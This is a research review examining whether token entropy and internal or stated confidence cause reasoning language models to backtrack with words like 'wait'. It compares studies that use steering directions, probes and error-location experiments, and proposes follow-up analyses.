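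Temperature may explain some of the differences between tasks. The regression pooled all four temperatures without adjusting for them, and temperature affects both what the model writes and how often it changes course. In crosswords, shifts were twice as common at the highest temperature as on average, whereas in mathematics they were less common. But the negative link in mathematics also appeared when the researchers ran the regression separately at each temperature for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The odds ratios were 0.63 at temperature 0.05 and 0.67 at 0.7, with no clear effect at the other two temperatures.

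The pooled drop in accuracy, from 16.4% without a shift to 2.6% with one, is misleading because about 83% of the traces with shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, though the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the regression controlled for the problem. The evidence that shifts reduce accuracy is clearer in mathematics.

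The prompts also make it hard to call the shifts spontaneous. The crossword prompt told the model to check its answer and, if a check failed, to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider". A model that followed this instruction would backtrack because it had detected an error, regardless of its entropy.

The study also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but it reports conflicting shift rates. The main text gives a rate between 0.00% and 0.25%, depending on temperature, and refers to an appendix table where the rates are between 4.70% and 5.17%. Another table, in the main text, has 4.96%, the average of the appendix rates over four temperatures. Since the two tables agree, the lower range is probably left over from an earlier draft.

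Even the higher rate probably understates how often R1 changes course. R1 answered only about 54% of the problems correctly when it made no shift, while Yan and colleagues' much smaller Llama model, trained on R1's output, scored 86% on the same benchmark. Something in the set-up, perhaps a length limit or the required answer format, seems to have kept R1 from working normally. The labelling procedure also used only the first 4,096 characters of each trace (roughly 1,000 tokens), so it would have missed any later shift.

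*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Illusion of Insight* as showing that markers such as "wait" arise from high-entropy states. *The Illusion of Insight* does not support this, because its analysis relates shifts to the average entropy of whole traces, not to entropy at the word "wait", and finds no general link. Its summary, "High entropy does not cause more spontaneous pivots", is also too strong, because a regression on trace averages can't establish what causes a pivot or rule out a brief rise in entropy just before one.

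### Forcing a second look

Although high entropy did not reliably predict shifts, it helped predict when reconsidering would improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, *The Illusion of Insight* had the model answer each question, then asked again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Crosswords improved by only 0.45 points and Rush Hour hardly at all.

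The gains were larger among responses in the top fifth by entropy. With three other wordings of the cue, each additional standard deviation of entropy in the first response was associated with 2.2 to 2.5 times the odds of a correct second answer. This analysis controlled for whether the first answer was right. It was also meant to control for the problem, but the description mentions 500 pairs of responses for 500 problems, and one pair per problem would be too few for that.

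Forced reconsideration raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points, on a fairly small subset of responses, but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.2. Without a control that gives the model a second pass with a neutral prompt, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the cue and how much from the extra room to work. A larger gain at high entropy is also partly expected, because those first answers are probably wrong more often, which leaves more to fix.

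The experiment suggests that a model could use entropy to decide when to reconsider, but the results on spontaneous shifts suggest that these small models mostly did not do so.

### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

*Oops, Wait* measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the next word. The researchers cut a trace off at successive points, prompted the model to answer straight away, and computed the probability it gave to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits in order:

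P(408) = P(4) × P(0 | 4) × P(8 | 40)

Traces that reach the right answer show the jump in probability mentioned earlier. The study locates this jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeds the average of the previous four. It calls a "wait" before the jump a rethink and a "wait" after it a recall.

The study compares two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek trained one on about 800,000 examples, while the other, s1.1-32B, was trained on about 1,000. A rethink "wait" in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely as one in s1.1 to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the answer's probability, measured over the next 384 tokens. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "wait"s, and most led to rises of less than 40 points. The two models wrote similar numbers of recall "wait"s.

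Since the study tracks the probability of the correct answer, a low value before the jump could mean that the model was unsure or that it was confident in a wrong answer. The rethink "wait"s are therefore compatible with both the uncertainty hypothesis and the error hypothesis. The recall "wait"s are harder to explain under either hypothesis, because they come when the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. They look more like a habit of checking. Without a baseline for how often a jump follows an ordinary sentence, the rises after "wait" cannot be attributed to the word. *Oops, Wait* describes its analysis as correlational.

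The paper also links "wait" to verbalised confidence. For each trace, the researchers added up the probabilities of paragraph-opening words that are more common in correct traces, such as "therefore", and subtracted those of words more common in incorrect traces, such as "wait" and "alternatively". This difference rose with the model's stated confidence, with Spearman rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00 across four models. The correlations are probably this high because they compare a few confidence levels, not thousands of individual traces. For example, five points with two neighbours swapped give a correlation of exactly 0.9000. The result suggests that low-confidence traces contain more "wait"s, but not that confidence falls just before each one.

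### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different lengths of text. Yan and colleagues looked at one step at a time, about 38 per question, while *The Illusion of Insight* uses whole-trace averages. If the step before a single reflection has 0.135 more entropy than it otherwise would, the average over a 38-step trace rises by less than 0.004. Ordinary variation between traces would be many times larger, making the rise very hard to detect. A trace average also includes everything after the shift, so if a new method lets the model proceed with more certainty, the shift lowers the average.

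A step may still be too coarse a unit for measuring uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found no link between a sentence's entropy and backtracking when they considered only sentences that propose an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that token entropy might miss the relevant kind of doubt, because a model following a wrong line of reasoning can still predict each next word easily even if it is unsure of the answer.

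The studies also count different events. In the invented trace for 17 × 24, the model writes "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58" and later "Hmm, let me try another way". Yan and colleagues' keywords would catch the first passage and miss the second. The instructions *The Illusion of Insight* gave its human annotators would do the reverse, since they exclude small arithmetic fixes and include changes of method. Yan and colleagues counted more than 12 reflections per question by keyword, while *The Illusion of Insight* found shifts in fewer than one trace in ten. Kim and colleagues argue that many uses of "wait" express uncertainty without changing the model's course. If they are right, entropy could be linked to reflection in general but not to changes of strategy.

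The studies also used different models. Yan and colleagues used one trained on R1's long traces, in which reflection is frequent. *The Illusion of Insight* mostly used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 750 tokens per mathematics response, which leaves little room for repeated checking. Results from a model that has barely learned to backtrack are weak evidence about what triggers backtracking in a model that does it constantly.

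### Difficulty as a confounder

Difficult problems could link entropy and reflection even if neither affected the other, because a model is likely to be less certain throughout a hard problem and also reflects more. For Yan and colleagues' Llama model on GSM8K, reflections made up 25.8% of steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Their entropy comparison pooled all the questions, so some of the 0.135 gap may come from hard questions contributing more of the steps that precede reflections.

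These reflection rates also limit how much of the gap difficulty can explain. If every question were either easy or hard, with these rates, the share of steps that come from hard questions would be at most about 13 or 14 percentage points higher among steps before reflections than among other steps. For difficulty to produce the whole gap, steps on hard questions would need about 1.0 more entropy on average than steps on easy ones. That difference is far too large, since entropy averages about 0.64 over all steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Finer differences between questions could explain more, but a good part of the gap probably remains within questions of similar difficulty.

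Difficulty has a much larger effect on accuracy. In *The Illusion of Insight*, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 38 points lower in traces with a shift than in traces without one. The gap shrank to about 8 points when the regression compared traces of the same problem, so most of it came from the model shifting more on problems it was going to get wrong anyway. Yan and colleagues similarly found that accuracy fell as the rate of reflection rose, but not within each level of difficulty.

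### A comparison within the same problem

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would sample perhaps 30 traces per problem, at a fixed temperature, from one reasoning model on a few hundred problems that the model solves about half the time. We would learn little about the role of errors from problems it always solves or always fails.

At each step boundary, the researchers would record the entropy of the preceding step, the model's confidence in its current answer, and whether the text so far contained a mistake. A judge that could not see these measurements would label what came next as no reflection, a check that kept the answer, a change of method, or a change of answer. With separate labels, the researchers could test whether entropy predicts all four outcomes or only some.

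The analysis would then estimate the probability p that a reflection follows a given step:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁(H − H̄) + β₂H̄ + γC + δE + controls

Here α is a baseline for each problem, which removes differences in difficulty. H is the entropy of the step, and H̄ is the average entropy of the steps up to that point in the trace. C is the model's confidence in its current answer, and E is 1 if the text so far contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. The controls would include the step's length, its position in the trace, whether it was mostly prose or arithmetic, and whether it was already part of a reflection. H̄ would include only earlier steps, so that the effects of a reflection don't enter the measure meant to predict it.

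If β₁ is positive and β₂ is near zero or negative, the results of Yan and colleagues and of *The Illusion of Insight* are compatible. Models would then reflect after local rises in entropy, but not more often in traces that are uncertain throughout. If β₁ falls to zero once the controls are added, the original gap came from the kind of text that precedes reflections. A negative γ would mean that low confidence in the answer predicts reflection beyond what token entropy captures. If the error hypothesis is right, δ should be positive even when entropy and confidence are held constant.

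Each trace records only one continuation, so a "wait" that the model had a 30% chance of writing looks the same as one it was almost certain to write. The researchers could estimate the probability of reflection by sampling 50 continuations from each of a set of selected step boundaries. Comparing boundaries from the same problem would show whether the model is more likely to reflect where it is uncertain, where it is wrong, or only where it is both.

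## Does the model's internal confidence cause backtracking?

Comparing entropy before reflections with entropy elsewhere can show only that uncertainty and backtracking are correlated. Steering, which Yan and colleagues used to change how often a model reflects, is a more direct test of whether uncertainty causes backtracking. Cheng and colleagues steered three models along a direction for confidence. Lowering confidence made the models much more likely to reopen an answer they had just proposed, and raising it made them more likely to leave the answer alone. This is good evidence that low confidence in an answer can cause backtracking, but weaker evidence that it is the usual cause.

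### Where the model stops or goes on

Cheng and colleagues studied the point just after a model proposes an answer, where it either finishes or keeps reasoning. They tested Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and R1-Distill (which DeepSeek trained on R1's output) on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. To find the proposals, they had another language model list every distinct answer in a trace. They then tagged each sentence that contained one of these answers and had that model pick out the ones that settled on an answer. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts as a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is X" does not.

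The researchers compared this procedure with their own annotations of 60 Olmo 3 traces. On mathematics, 91% of the sentences it selected were real proposals, and it found 79% of the proposals the researchers had marked. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. The researchers also used these traces to refine the instructions, so accuracy on new traces may be a little lower.

When a model reworks a problem after proposing an answer, it usually reaches the same answer again. In traces with only one distinct answer, Olmo 3 proposed it 8.6 times on average, Qwen 3 6.0 times and R1-Distill 4.7 times.

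A marker word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" directly followed 52% to 62% of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but only 1% to 2% of final proposals. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the probability of a marker word as the next token to measure how likely the model was to backtrack. This probability was usually either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so whether a marker word comes next is mostly settled by the time the proposal ends. This fits the high average probability of "wait" that Ding and colleagues found in a smaller model.

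It also helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found no link between the entropy of a proposal sentence and whether the model stopped. A sentence that repeats an earlier answer is easy to predict, even if the model is unsure the answer is right. They give no figures for this comparison, so the relationship could be absent or too small to detect.

### Verbalised confidence is a weak guide to stopping

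Verbalised confidence predicted stopping slightly better than entropy did. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 9, and across more than 67,000 proposals, the Spearman rank correlation between this rating and whether the model stopped at the proposal was 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the researchers compared proposals only with others in the same trace. Because most proposals are not final, the highest possible correlations were 0.59 and 0.57 respectively, so the observed values are stronger than they look but still low.

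The correlation between the models' ratings and when they stopped was 0.21 in traces that ended in the right answer and 0.01 in traces that did not. One explanation is that models sometimes give up. Cheng and colleagues noticed traces in which the model remarked on how long it had already spent and then settled for an answer without sounding confident.

### Steering confidence changes the odds of backtracking

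The confidence direction is the difference, described earlier, between average activations for high-rated and low-rated proposals. Cheng and colleagues took these activations at the end of the rating question, then added the direction at the end of the proposal itself, where there was no rating question:

h′ = h + α n v̂

Here h is the activation, v̂ is the confidence direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α adds confidence and a negative α removes it.

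For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between activations at final and mid-trace proposals. This direction comes from the behaviour they wanted to change, so it should steer that behaviour well. The table shows the effects of steering a single token on 500 test proposals, about half of them final. Marker-word effects are in percentage points and rating effects in points on the 0–9 scale.

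| Model | Direction | Marker word, direction subtracted | Marker word, direction added | Rating, direction subtracted | Rating, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36.1 | −22.4 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +25.8 | −29.8 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +42.3 | −22.2 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +39.9 | −24.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | +40.3 | −34.1 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
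| R1-Distill | Commitment | +43.2 | −38.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The researchers built the confidence direction without any information about backtracking, yet it changed the probability of a marker word about as much as the commitment direction did. In Olmo 3, subtracting this direction at a final proposal, where the model was about to stop, raised the probability of a marker word by 42.5 percentage points.

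The reverse did not hold, as steering along the commitment direction barely changed the model's rating. The average effect was below one point in every group when the researchers grouped proposals by initial rating. The two directions are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where confidence steering worked best (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

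This asymmetry suggests that confidence influences whether the model stops or continues reasoning, while the commitment direction acts closer to the output. When Cheng and colleagues converted the directions into the words they promote, Olmo 3's confidence direction gave "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction gave "However", "But" and "Therefore" at its negative end, and the beginning of the tag that closes the reasoning at its positive end. Making that tag more likely would end a trace without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

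Two controls rule out simpler explanations. The researchers built a third direction from proposals with high and low marker-word probability. It steered marker words better than either of the other two but barely changed the ratings, so the confidence direction does not just encode next-token probability. Ratings also tend to rise as a trace goes on, so the researchers rebuilt the confidence direction from high- and low-rated proposals at similar positions in their traces. This version kept 89% of the original effect on marker words.

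The size of the intervention is a bigger concern. The table uses α = 1, which adds a vector as long as a typical activation at that layer, probably far more than confidence varies in normal use. Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the results, because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, including at Olmo 3's mid-trace proposals, where there was room to move either way (30 points up and 37 down). But an effect at that strength is weak evidence of how much ordinary changes in confidence matter.

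### Longer traces without better answers

Cheng and colleagues also kept steering the model after a proposal, at lower strengths chosen for each model. The table compares the rest of the trace with unsteered continuations from the same point. Lengths and proposal counts are for mid-trace proposals only, while accuracy combines mid-trace and final proposals.

| Model | Confidence | Extra tokens | Extra proposals | Accuracy, points |
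|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Lowered | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Raised | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Lowered | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 | Raised | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill | Lowered | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| R1-Distill | Raised | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |

Lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens on average but did not improve accuracy. The researchers then studied questions on which a model sometimes proposed a right answer and sometimes a wrong one. They took 186 wrong proposals and 163 right ones across the three models and ran four continuations from each. Without steering, 121 of the 744 continuations from wrong proposals ended in the right answer, and 58 of the 652 continuations from right proposals ended in a wrong one. Lowering confidence raised both counts by 15, to 136 and 73.

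These numbers are small, and the changes within each model could easily be noise. But they fit the idea that low confidence makes the model reconsider both right and wrong answers, and that the result then depends on whether it can solve the problem. Raising confidence had the opposite effect, with fewer corrections (97) and fewer new mistakes (45).

Steering from the start of the trace is harder because nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be. Weak steering (α = 0.1) shortened responses by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, though only the largest drop, for Olmo 3, was clearly distinguishable from zero. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but saved only 3% to 10% of the tokens. Raising confidence early may reduce accuracy by discouraging the model from exploring while it is still choosing an approach.

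### What the other directions represent

Researchers had steered backtracking before, but without showing that the direction represented confidence. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces from three DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The labels included backtracking, where the model abandons its approach, and uncertainty estimation, where it states how sure or unsure it is. They computed a direction for each label as the difference between its average activation and the overall average, then tested the directions on 50 new tasks. Adding a direction increased the matching behaviour, and subtracting the direction reduced it.

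Most of these directions were distinct, so expressing uncertainty and backtracking are at least partly separate in the activations. The averages included up to ten tokens of the labelled sentences, so the directions may capture how a model talks when it is uncertain as well as the state that leads it to talk that way. As Cheng and colleagues point out, Venhoff and colleagues evaluated each direction on the behaviour it came from. Testing the uncertainty hypothesis requires adding the uncertainty direction and counting backtracking.

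In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a steering direction from activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, usually at the beginning of the preceding sentence. They used it to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They also ran the same traces through the base Llama model, which had never been trained to write long reasoning traces, and computed a second direction from its activations.

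The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model, but not the base model, write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The base model apparently already represents something that reasoning training later connects to backtracking. The direction from the base model does not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract than the word.

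Ward, Lin and colleagues tested whether the direction that induces backtracking represents uncertainty, which is an obvious candidate. In a post on the Alignment Forum, they describe the results as inconclusive and say they are still not sure what the direction represents, or whether it represents a single concept. The direction was active across most of the text, including places with no backtracking, and some backtracks occurred without it. Steering with it induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that the model combines.

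In one of their baselines, adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often while the text stayed coherent, though the effect was much smaller than the backtracking direction's. Disturbing a model's activations may therefore be enough to cause some backtracking, even if the disturbance is unrelated to confidence. Steering studies should control for this by also testing a random direction of the same size.

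Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features, on the same Llama reasoning model and its base model. Out of 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" at the token just before it and the 50 that most lowered that probability. To score the features, they estimated how much the probability would change if each one were set to zero. They used a linear approximation based on gradients because switching off every feature in turn would have taken too long.

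Troitskii and colleagues report that the features that lower the probability of "wait" are linked to expressions of uncertainty, as well as to restarting and wrapping up. If uncertainty made the model more likely to write "wait", we would expect features linked to uncertainty among the 50 that raise its probability. When they strengthened one of the features that lower it on a problem about prime numbers, the model wrote "I don't know" over and over. This is only one example, and the feature could lower the probability of "wait" just because the two phrases compete for the same place in the sentence. Still, it shows that a model can express more uncertainty while becoming less likely to reopen its answer.

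They also steered four of the features on 100 competition problems. Median response length grew by 21% to 45%, even for the three features selected for lowering the probability of "wait". Accuracy was between 79% and 84% for those three, compared with 81% without steering, and fell to 61% for the one that raised the probability of "wait". Steering a feature at high strength evidently changes more than the probability of "wait".

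### Does writing down the uncertainty help?

Kim and colleagues argue that a model's internal confidence becomes useful only when the model writes it down. A model that has gone wrong can keep producing sensible-looking steps that bring it no closer to the answer. They propose that phrases like "I'm not sure" or "Is that step correct?", which they call epistemic verbalisation, give the model something to act on in later steps. On this account, "wait" matters only as one way of expressing doubt.

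They support this with a bound on how long reasoning takes. Let H₀ be the model's uncertainty about the answer at the start, measured as entropy, and ε the level at which it is sure enough to stop. Suppose each step has at least a probability p of containing an expression of doubt that lowers the uncertainty by at least δ. Then the expected number of steps T satisfies:

E[T] ≤ (H₀ − ε) / (pδ)

With H₀ = 2 bits, ε = 0.1, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the model would need at most 95 steps on average. But the bound assumes that expressing doubt reduces uncertainty, which is the claim in question. It also assumes that the other steps do not raise uncertainty on average.

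Another problem with the theory is that the model computes its internal assessment entirely from the text so far. For someone who already has the text and the model, writing the assessment down therefore adds no information, in the strict sense, about the answer. It can still make the assessment easier to use, because the model doesn't have to compute it again, but the bound does not describe this computational benefit.

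An assessment that the model hasn't written down can also affect later text, contrary to the theory. Later tokens in these models can draw on the activations at earlier tokens as well as the words. Cheng and colleagues changed the probability of a marker word by tens of percentage points by steering a single token, without changing any text.

They also compared steering with written confidence. At mid-trace proposals where the model was about to backtrack, they added a sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" and counted how often the model finished its reasoning within 128 tokens. The added sentence raised this rate more than steering at full strength did, by 16 points versus 11 for Olmo 3, 27 versus 16 for Qwen 3 and 44 versus 26 for R1-Distill. Much of the sentence's effect came from restating the answer, since a neutral "So the answer is X" raised the rate by 6, 18 and 24 points.

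Steering was far better at removing marker words such as "wait" than at stopping the model from reasoning. In Qwen 3, it cut the probability of these words from 83% to about 13%, but the share of traces that ended soon afterwards rose only from about 7% to 22%.

In the first of their two kinds of experiment, Kim and colleagues blocked 13 words, including "wait", "maybe", "check" and "correct", in two DeepSeek models of 32 and 14 billion parameters. Performance fell by 25% and 19%, and the models partly got around the block by expressing doubt in other words. Ding and colleagues found a smaller effect with a similar list in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some of the loss may come from making the text harder to write, since "check" and "correct" are ordinary words in mathematics. Blocking 13 equally common words with no link to doubt would help to separate this from the effect of suppressing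 doubt.

The second experiment trained models on 800 worked solutions full of hesitation, which used "wait" an average of 77 times each. For comparison, the researchers had either a stronger model or the student model itself rewrite the solutions to remove the expressions of doubt. The table shows how many of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Before training | Original solutions | Rewritten by stronger model | Rewritten by student |
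|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 24 | 22 | – | 7 |

The 14-billion-parameter model solved 18 problems after training on the original solutions and 4 after training on versions rewritten to remove doubt, a difference too large to be chance. But removing doubt also removes the false starts, checks and changes of method that go with it, and probably makes the solutions much shorter. The experiment therefore shows that something in the long, hesitant solutions helps models learn, but not that the uncertainty is what helps. The result reversed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model giving words like "wait" almost no probability before training.

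A more specific test would keep every check and change of method in the solutions and remove only the sentences that express doubt. If the theory is right, models trained on the edited solutions should do worse than models trained on the originals.

### Does confidence drive backtracking without steering?

Steering shows that changing a signal can change backtracking, but the model might normally backtrack for other reasons. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline speeds up the heart, but a particular racing heartbeat may be due to fever or caffeine. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the model may not naturally use the direction as strongly as steering applies it.

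They do have some evidence from unsteered traces, where they measured how far the activations at each test proposal pointed along the confidence direction and compared this with the probability of a marker word. The correlations were −0.68 for Olmo 3, −0.60 for Qwen 3 and −0.46 for R1-Distill, so the models were less likely to write a marker word where latent confidence was higher. The correlations for the models' own ratings were weaker, at −0.32, −0.22 and −0.28. Latent confidence also tracked whether a proposal was final in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64), but not in R1-Distill (0.00).

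Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Distill learned by imitating another model's traces. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Three models are too few to establish this, but a model that imitates text could plausibly learn when "wait" tends to appear without learning to stop when its confidence is high.

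*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The study used probes, which are classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it, and the models kept writing although they were already strongly confident. But backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in belief. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that these moments reflect genuine uncertainty and are not a performance.

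This counts against the idea that backtracking is only a stylistic habit. But the finding compares whole responses, so it does not establish that a shift in belief triggers a particular backtrack. Hard questions could produce both shifts and backtracking at different points in the trace, or a backtrack could cause the shift by leading the model to a better argument. The result is also in some tension with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models often rework answers without changing them. This may be because a belief can weaken and recover without the written answer changing. The studies may also count different events as backtracking.

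Ablation would test natural use more directly, by removing the signal from the model and observing what changes. Cheng and colleagues use the word for their controls on position and next-token probability, but they never remove the confidence direction. One way to do it is to set every proposal to average confidence:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v̂) v̂

Here μ is the average activation over proposals, and the other symbols are as before. The total amount of backtracking might hardly change, because the edit raises confidence at some proposals and lowers it at others. If uncertainty drives backtracking, it should become less common after proposals that originally had low confidence and more common after those that had high confidence. If the difference between the two groups remained, something other than this direction must be producing it. Confidence could still be a cause, since the model may represent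 it in several places, and Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals contribute.

Researchers could test how much confidence matters by copying the confidence component from the final proposal in a trace into an earlier proposal of the same answer, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Because the model itself produced the copied value, this avoids the problem of oversized steering. Suppose a marker word follows 60% of the earlier proposals and 2% of the final ones. If copying the component lowered the 60% to 40%, confidence would account for about a third of the gap. Doing the same along a random direction should have almost no effect.

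## Does uncertainty show where the errors are?

Low confidence can make a model recheck its work, which helps if the low confidence occurs mainly at mistakes. The model would then recheck mostly wrong steps, even with no separate way of detecting them. But if it were often unsure of correct steps and sure of wrong ones, it would mostly recheck correct steps and leave many mistakes in place.

In this invented example, a trace has 100 steps, 4 of them wrong, and a detector flags the 20 with the highest entropy.

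| | Wrong steps | Right steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (flagged) | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Confident (not flagged) | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The detector flags half of the wrong steps and only 19% of the right ones, so its flags do carry information about errors (AUROC about 0.66). Yet 90% of the flagged steps are right, mainly because errors are rare. If 40 of the 100 steps were wrong and the detector flagged the same proportions, about 64% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the confident errors but also flag more right steps.

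### Stated confidence barely moves at an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tests whether verbalised confidence drops at the step where a solution first goes wrong. The four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) are instruction-tuned and do not write long reasoning traces. Each model tried 400 or 550 mathematics problems, eight times per problem. After every step, it rated from 0 to 100% its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct, which Theron calls the on-track rating.

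Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, then located the earliest wrong step in each solution. It saw the reference solution but not the ratings. On a human-annotated benchmark, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 error-free ones. Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, which left 2,017 solutions with a located error. In 231 of these, the model still reached the right answer.

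| Model | Average on-track rating at the first error | Average on-track rating in error-free solutions | Rating fell 10 points or more at the first error | Same fall at a matching correct step | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

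The ratings for individual steps were much the same, between 95.3% and 99.9% at the first error. The AUROC compares only steps at the same position in a solution, because Theron counts every step from the first error onwards as off track. The step number alone therefore separates off-track steps from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74.

The models also did not combine their ratings sensibly. If each step has a 95% chance of being right given the earlier ones, a five-step solution has a 77% chance of being right throughout. Qwen's on-track rating at the first error was on average 9.2 points above the product of its step ratings. The on-track rating seems to repeat the latest step rating without allowing for the accumulated risk of error. Theron also tested whether ratings that fell at an error recovered unusually fast, which would hide the error from anything that monitored the ratings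 later. Theron found no sign of this, but only 53 errors had a suitable fall, 44 of them in Llama.

An AUROC near 0.5 is almost inevitable when a model gives the same number nearly every time, as Phi-4 did. The probabilities the model assigns to the possible numbers could still differ between right and wrong steps, and an expected rating like Cheng and colleagues' would reflect that difference. Theron's result is therefore evidence against relying on the written number, but it leaves open whether the model represents the error in some other form.

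### Token entropy is higher at errors, on average

Theron suggests that errors might show up in the models' token probabilities, but did not test this. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at errors made by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Ding and colleagues studied. To locate the errors, they split the model's traces on competition problems into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, judged whether each segment introduced an error that prevented a correct final answer, and people checked its judgments.

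Mean entropy rose sharply in the segment where the reasoning first went wrong, compared with the segments around it. This comparison holds the problem and the approximate position fixed. Invalid segments also had higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001), with a long tail of very uncertain segments. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the two groups could still overlap so much that an entropy threshold would miss many errors and flag many correct segments.

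In 43.5% of trajectories, just one segment was invalid, so the base rate is probably closer to the 4% in the invented example than to 40%. More than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the trace. This is partly because position was measured as a share of length, and incorrect traces ran much longer, mostly after the error. An error at segment 20 would be halfway through a trace that ended at the normal 40 segments, but only a fifth of the way through if the model went on to write 100. Still, the extra length suggests that much of the later reasoning fails to return to the original mistake.

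*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) looks at single tokens instead of segments. It tests four instruction-tuned models, similar in size to Theron's, on seven sets of problems that increase the number of reasoning steps. At the positions where key errors occur, average entropy was higher when the model wrote the wrong token than when it wrote the right one. This measurement is closer to the mistake than a segment average, but it is still a difference between averages.

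The spread of entropy within a passage may matter as well as its level. *FoE* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which an error not caused by an earlier one is most likely when both the mean and the variance of entropy are high in a short window. In this model, high values of both raise the risk by more than their separate effects would. Including the variance would recover some of the information that averaging hides. The model summarises the paper's findings and is not a separate measurement.

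### Is entropy better than stated confidence?

Entropy averaged over a whole response also distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. *REWIND* (2026) sampled repeated responses to the MATH-500 problems. Mean token entropy was 0.371 in incorrect responses and 0.177 in correct ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746. Theron's nearest equivalent, the lowest on-track rating in a solution, had an AUROC of 0.508 to 0.550.

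This comparison favours entropy because *REWIND*'s figure covers all the problems, so entropy can score well just by being higher on hard ones, whereas Theron removed the problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. But difficulty can't explain all of *REWIND*'s result. Among problems with both correct and incorrect responses, average entropy was higher for the incorrect ones 88% of the time.

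These results make it likely that token entropy carries more information about errors than the confidence an instruction-tuned model states while it is working. How much more is unclear, because the results come from different models and problems. A direct comparison would compute both signals at Theron's 2,017 errors and at correct steps in the same positions.

### Errors the model is confident about

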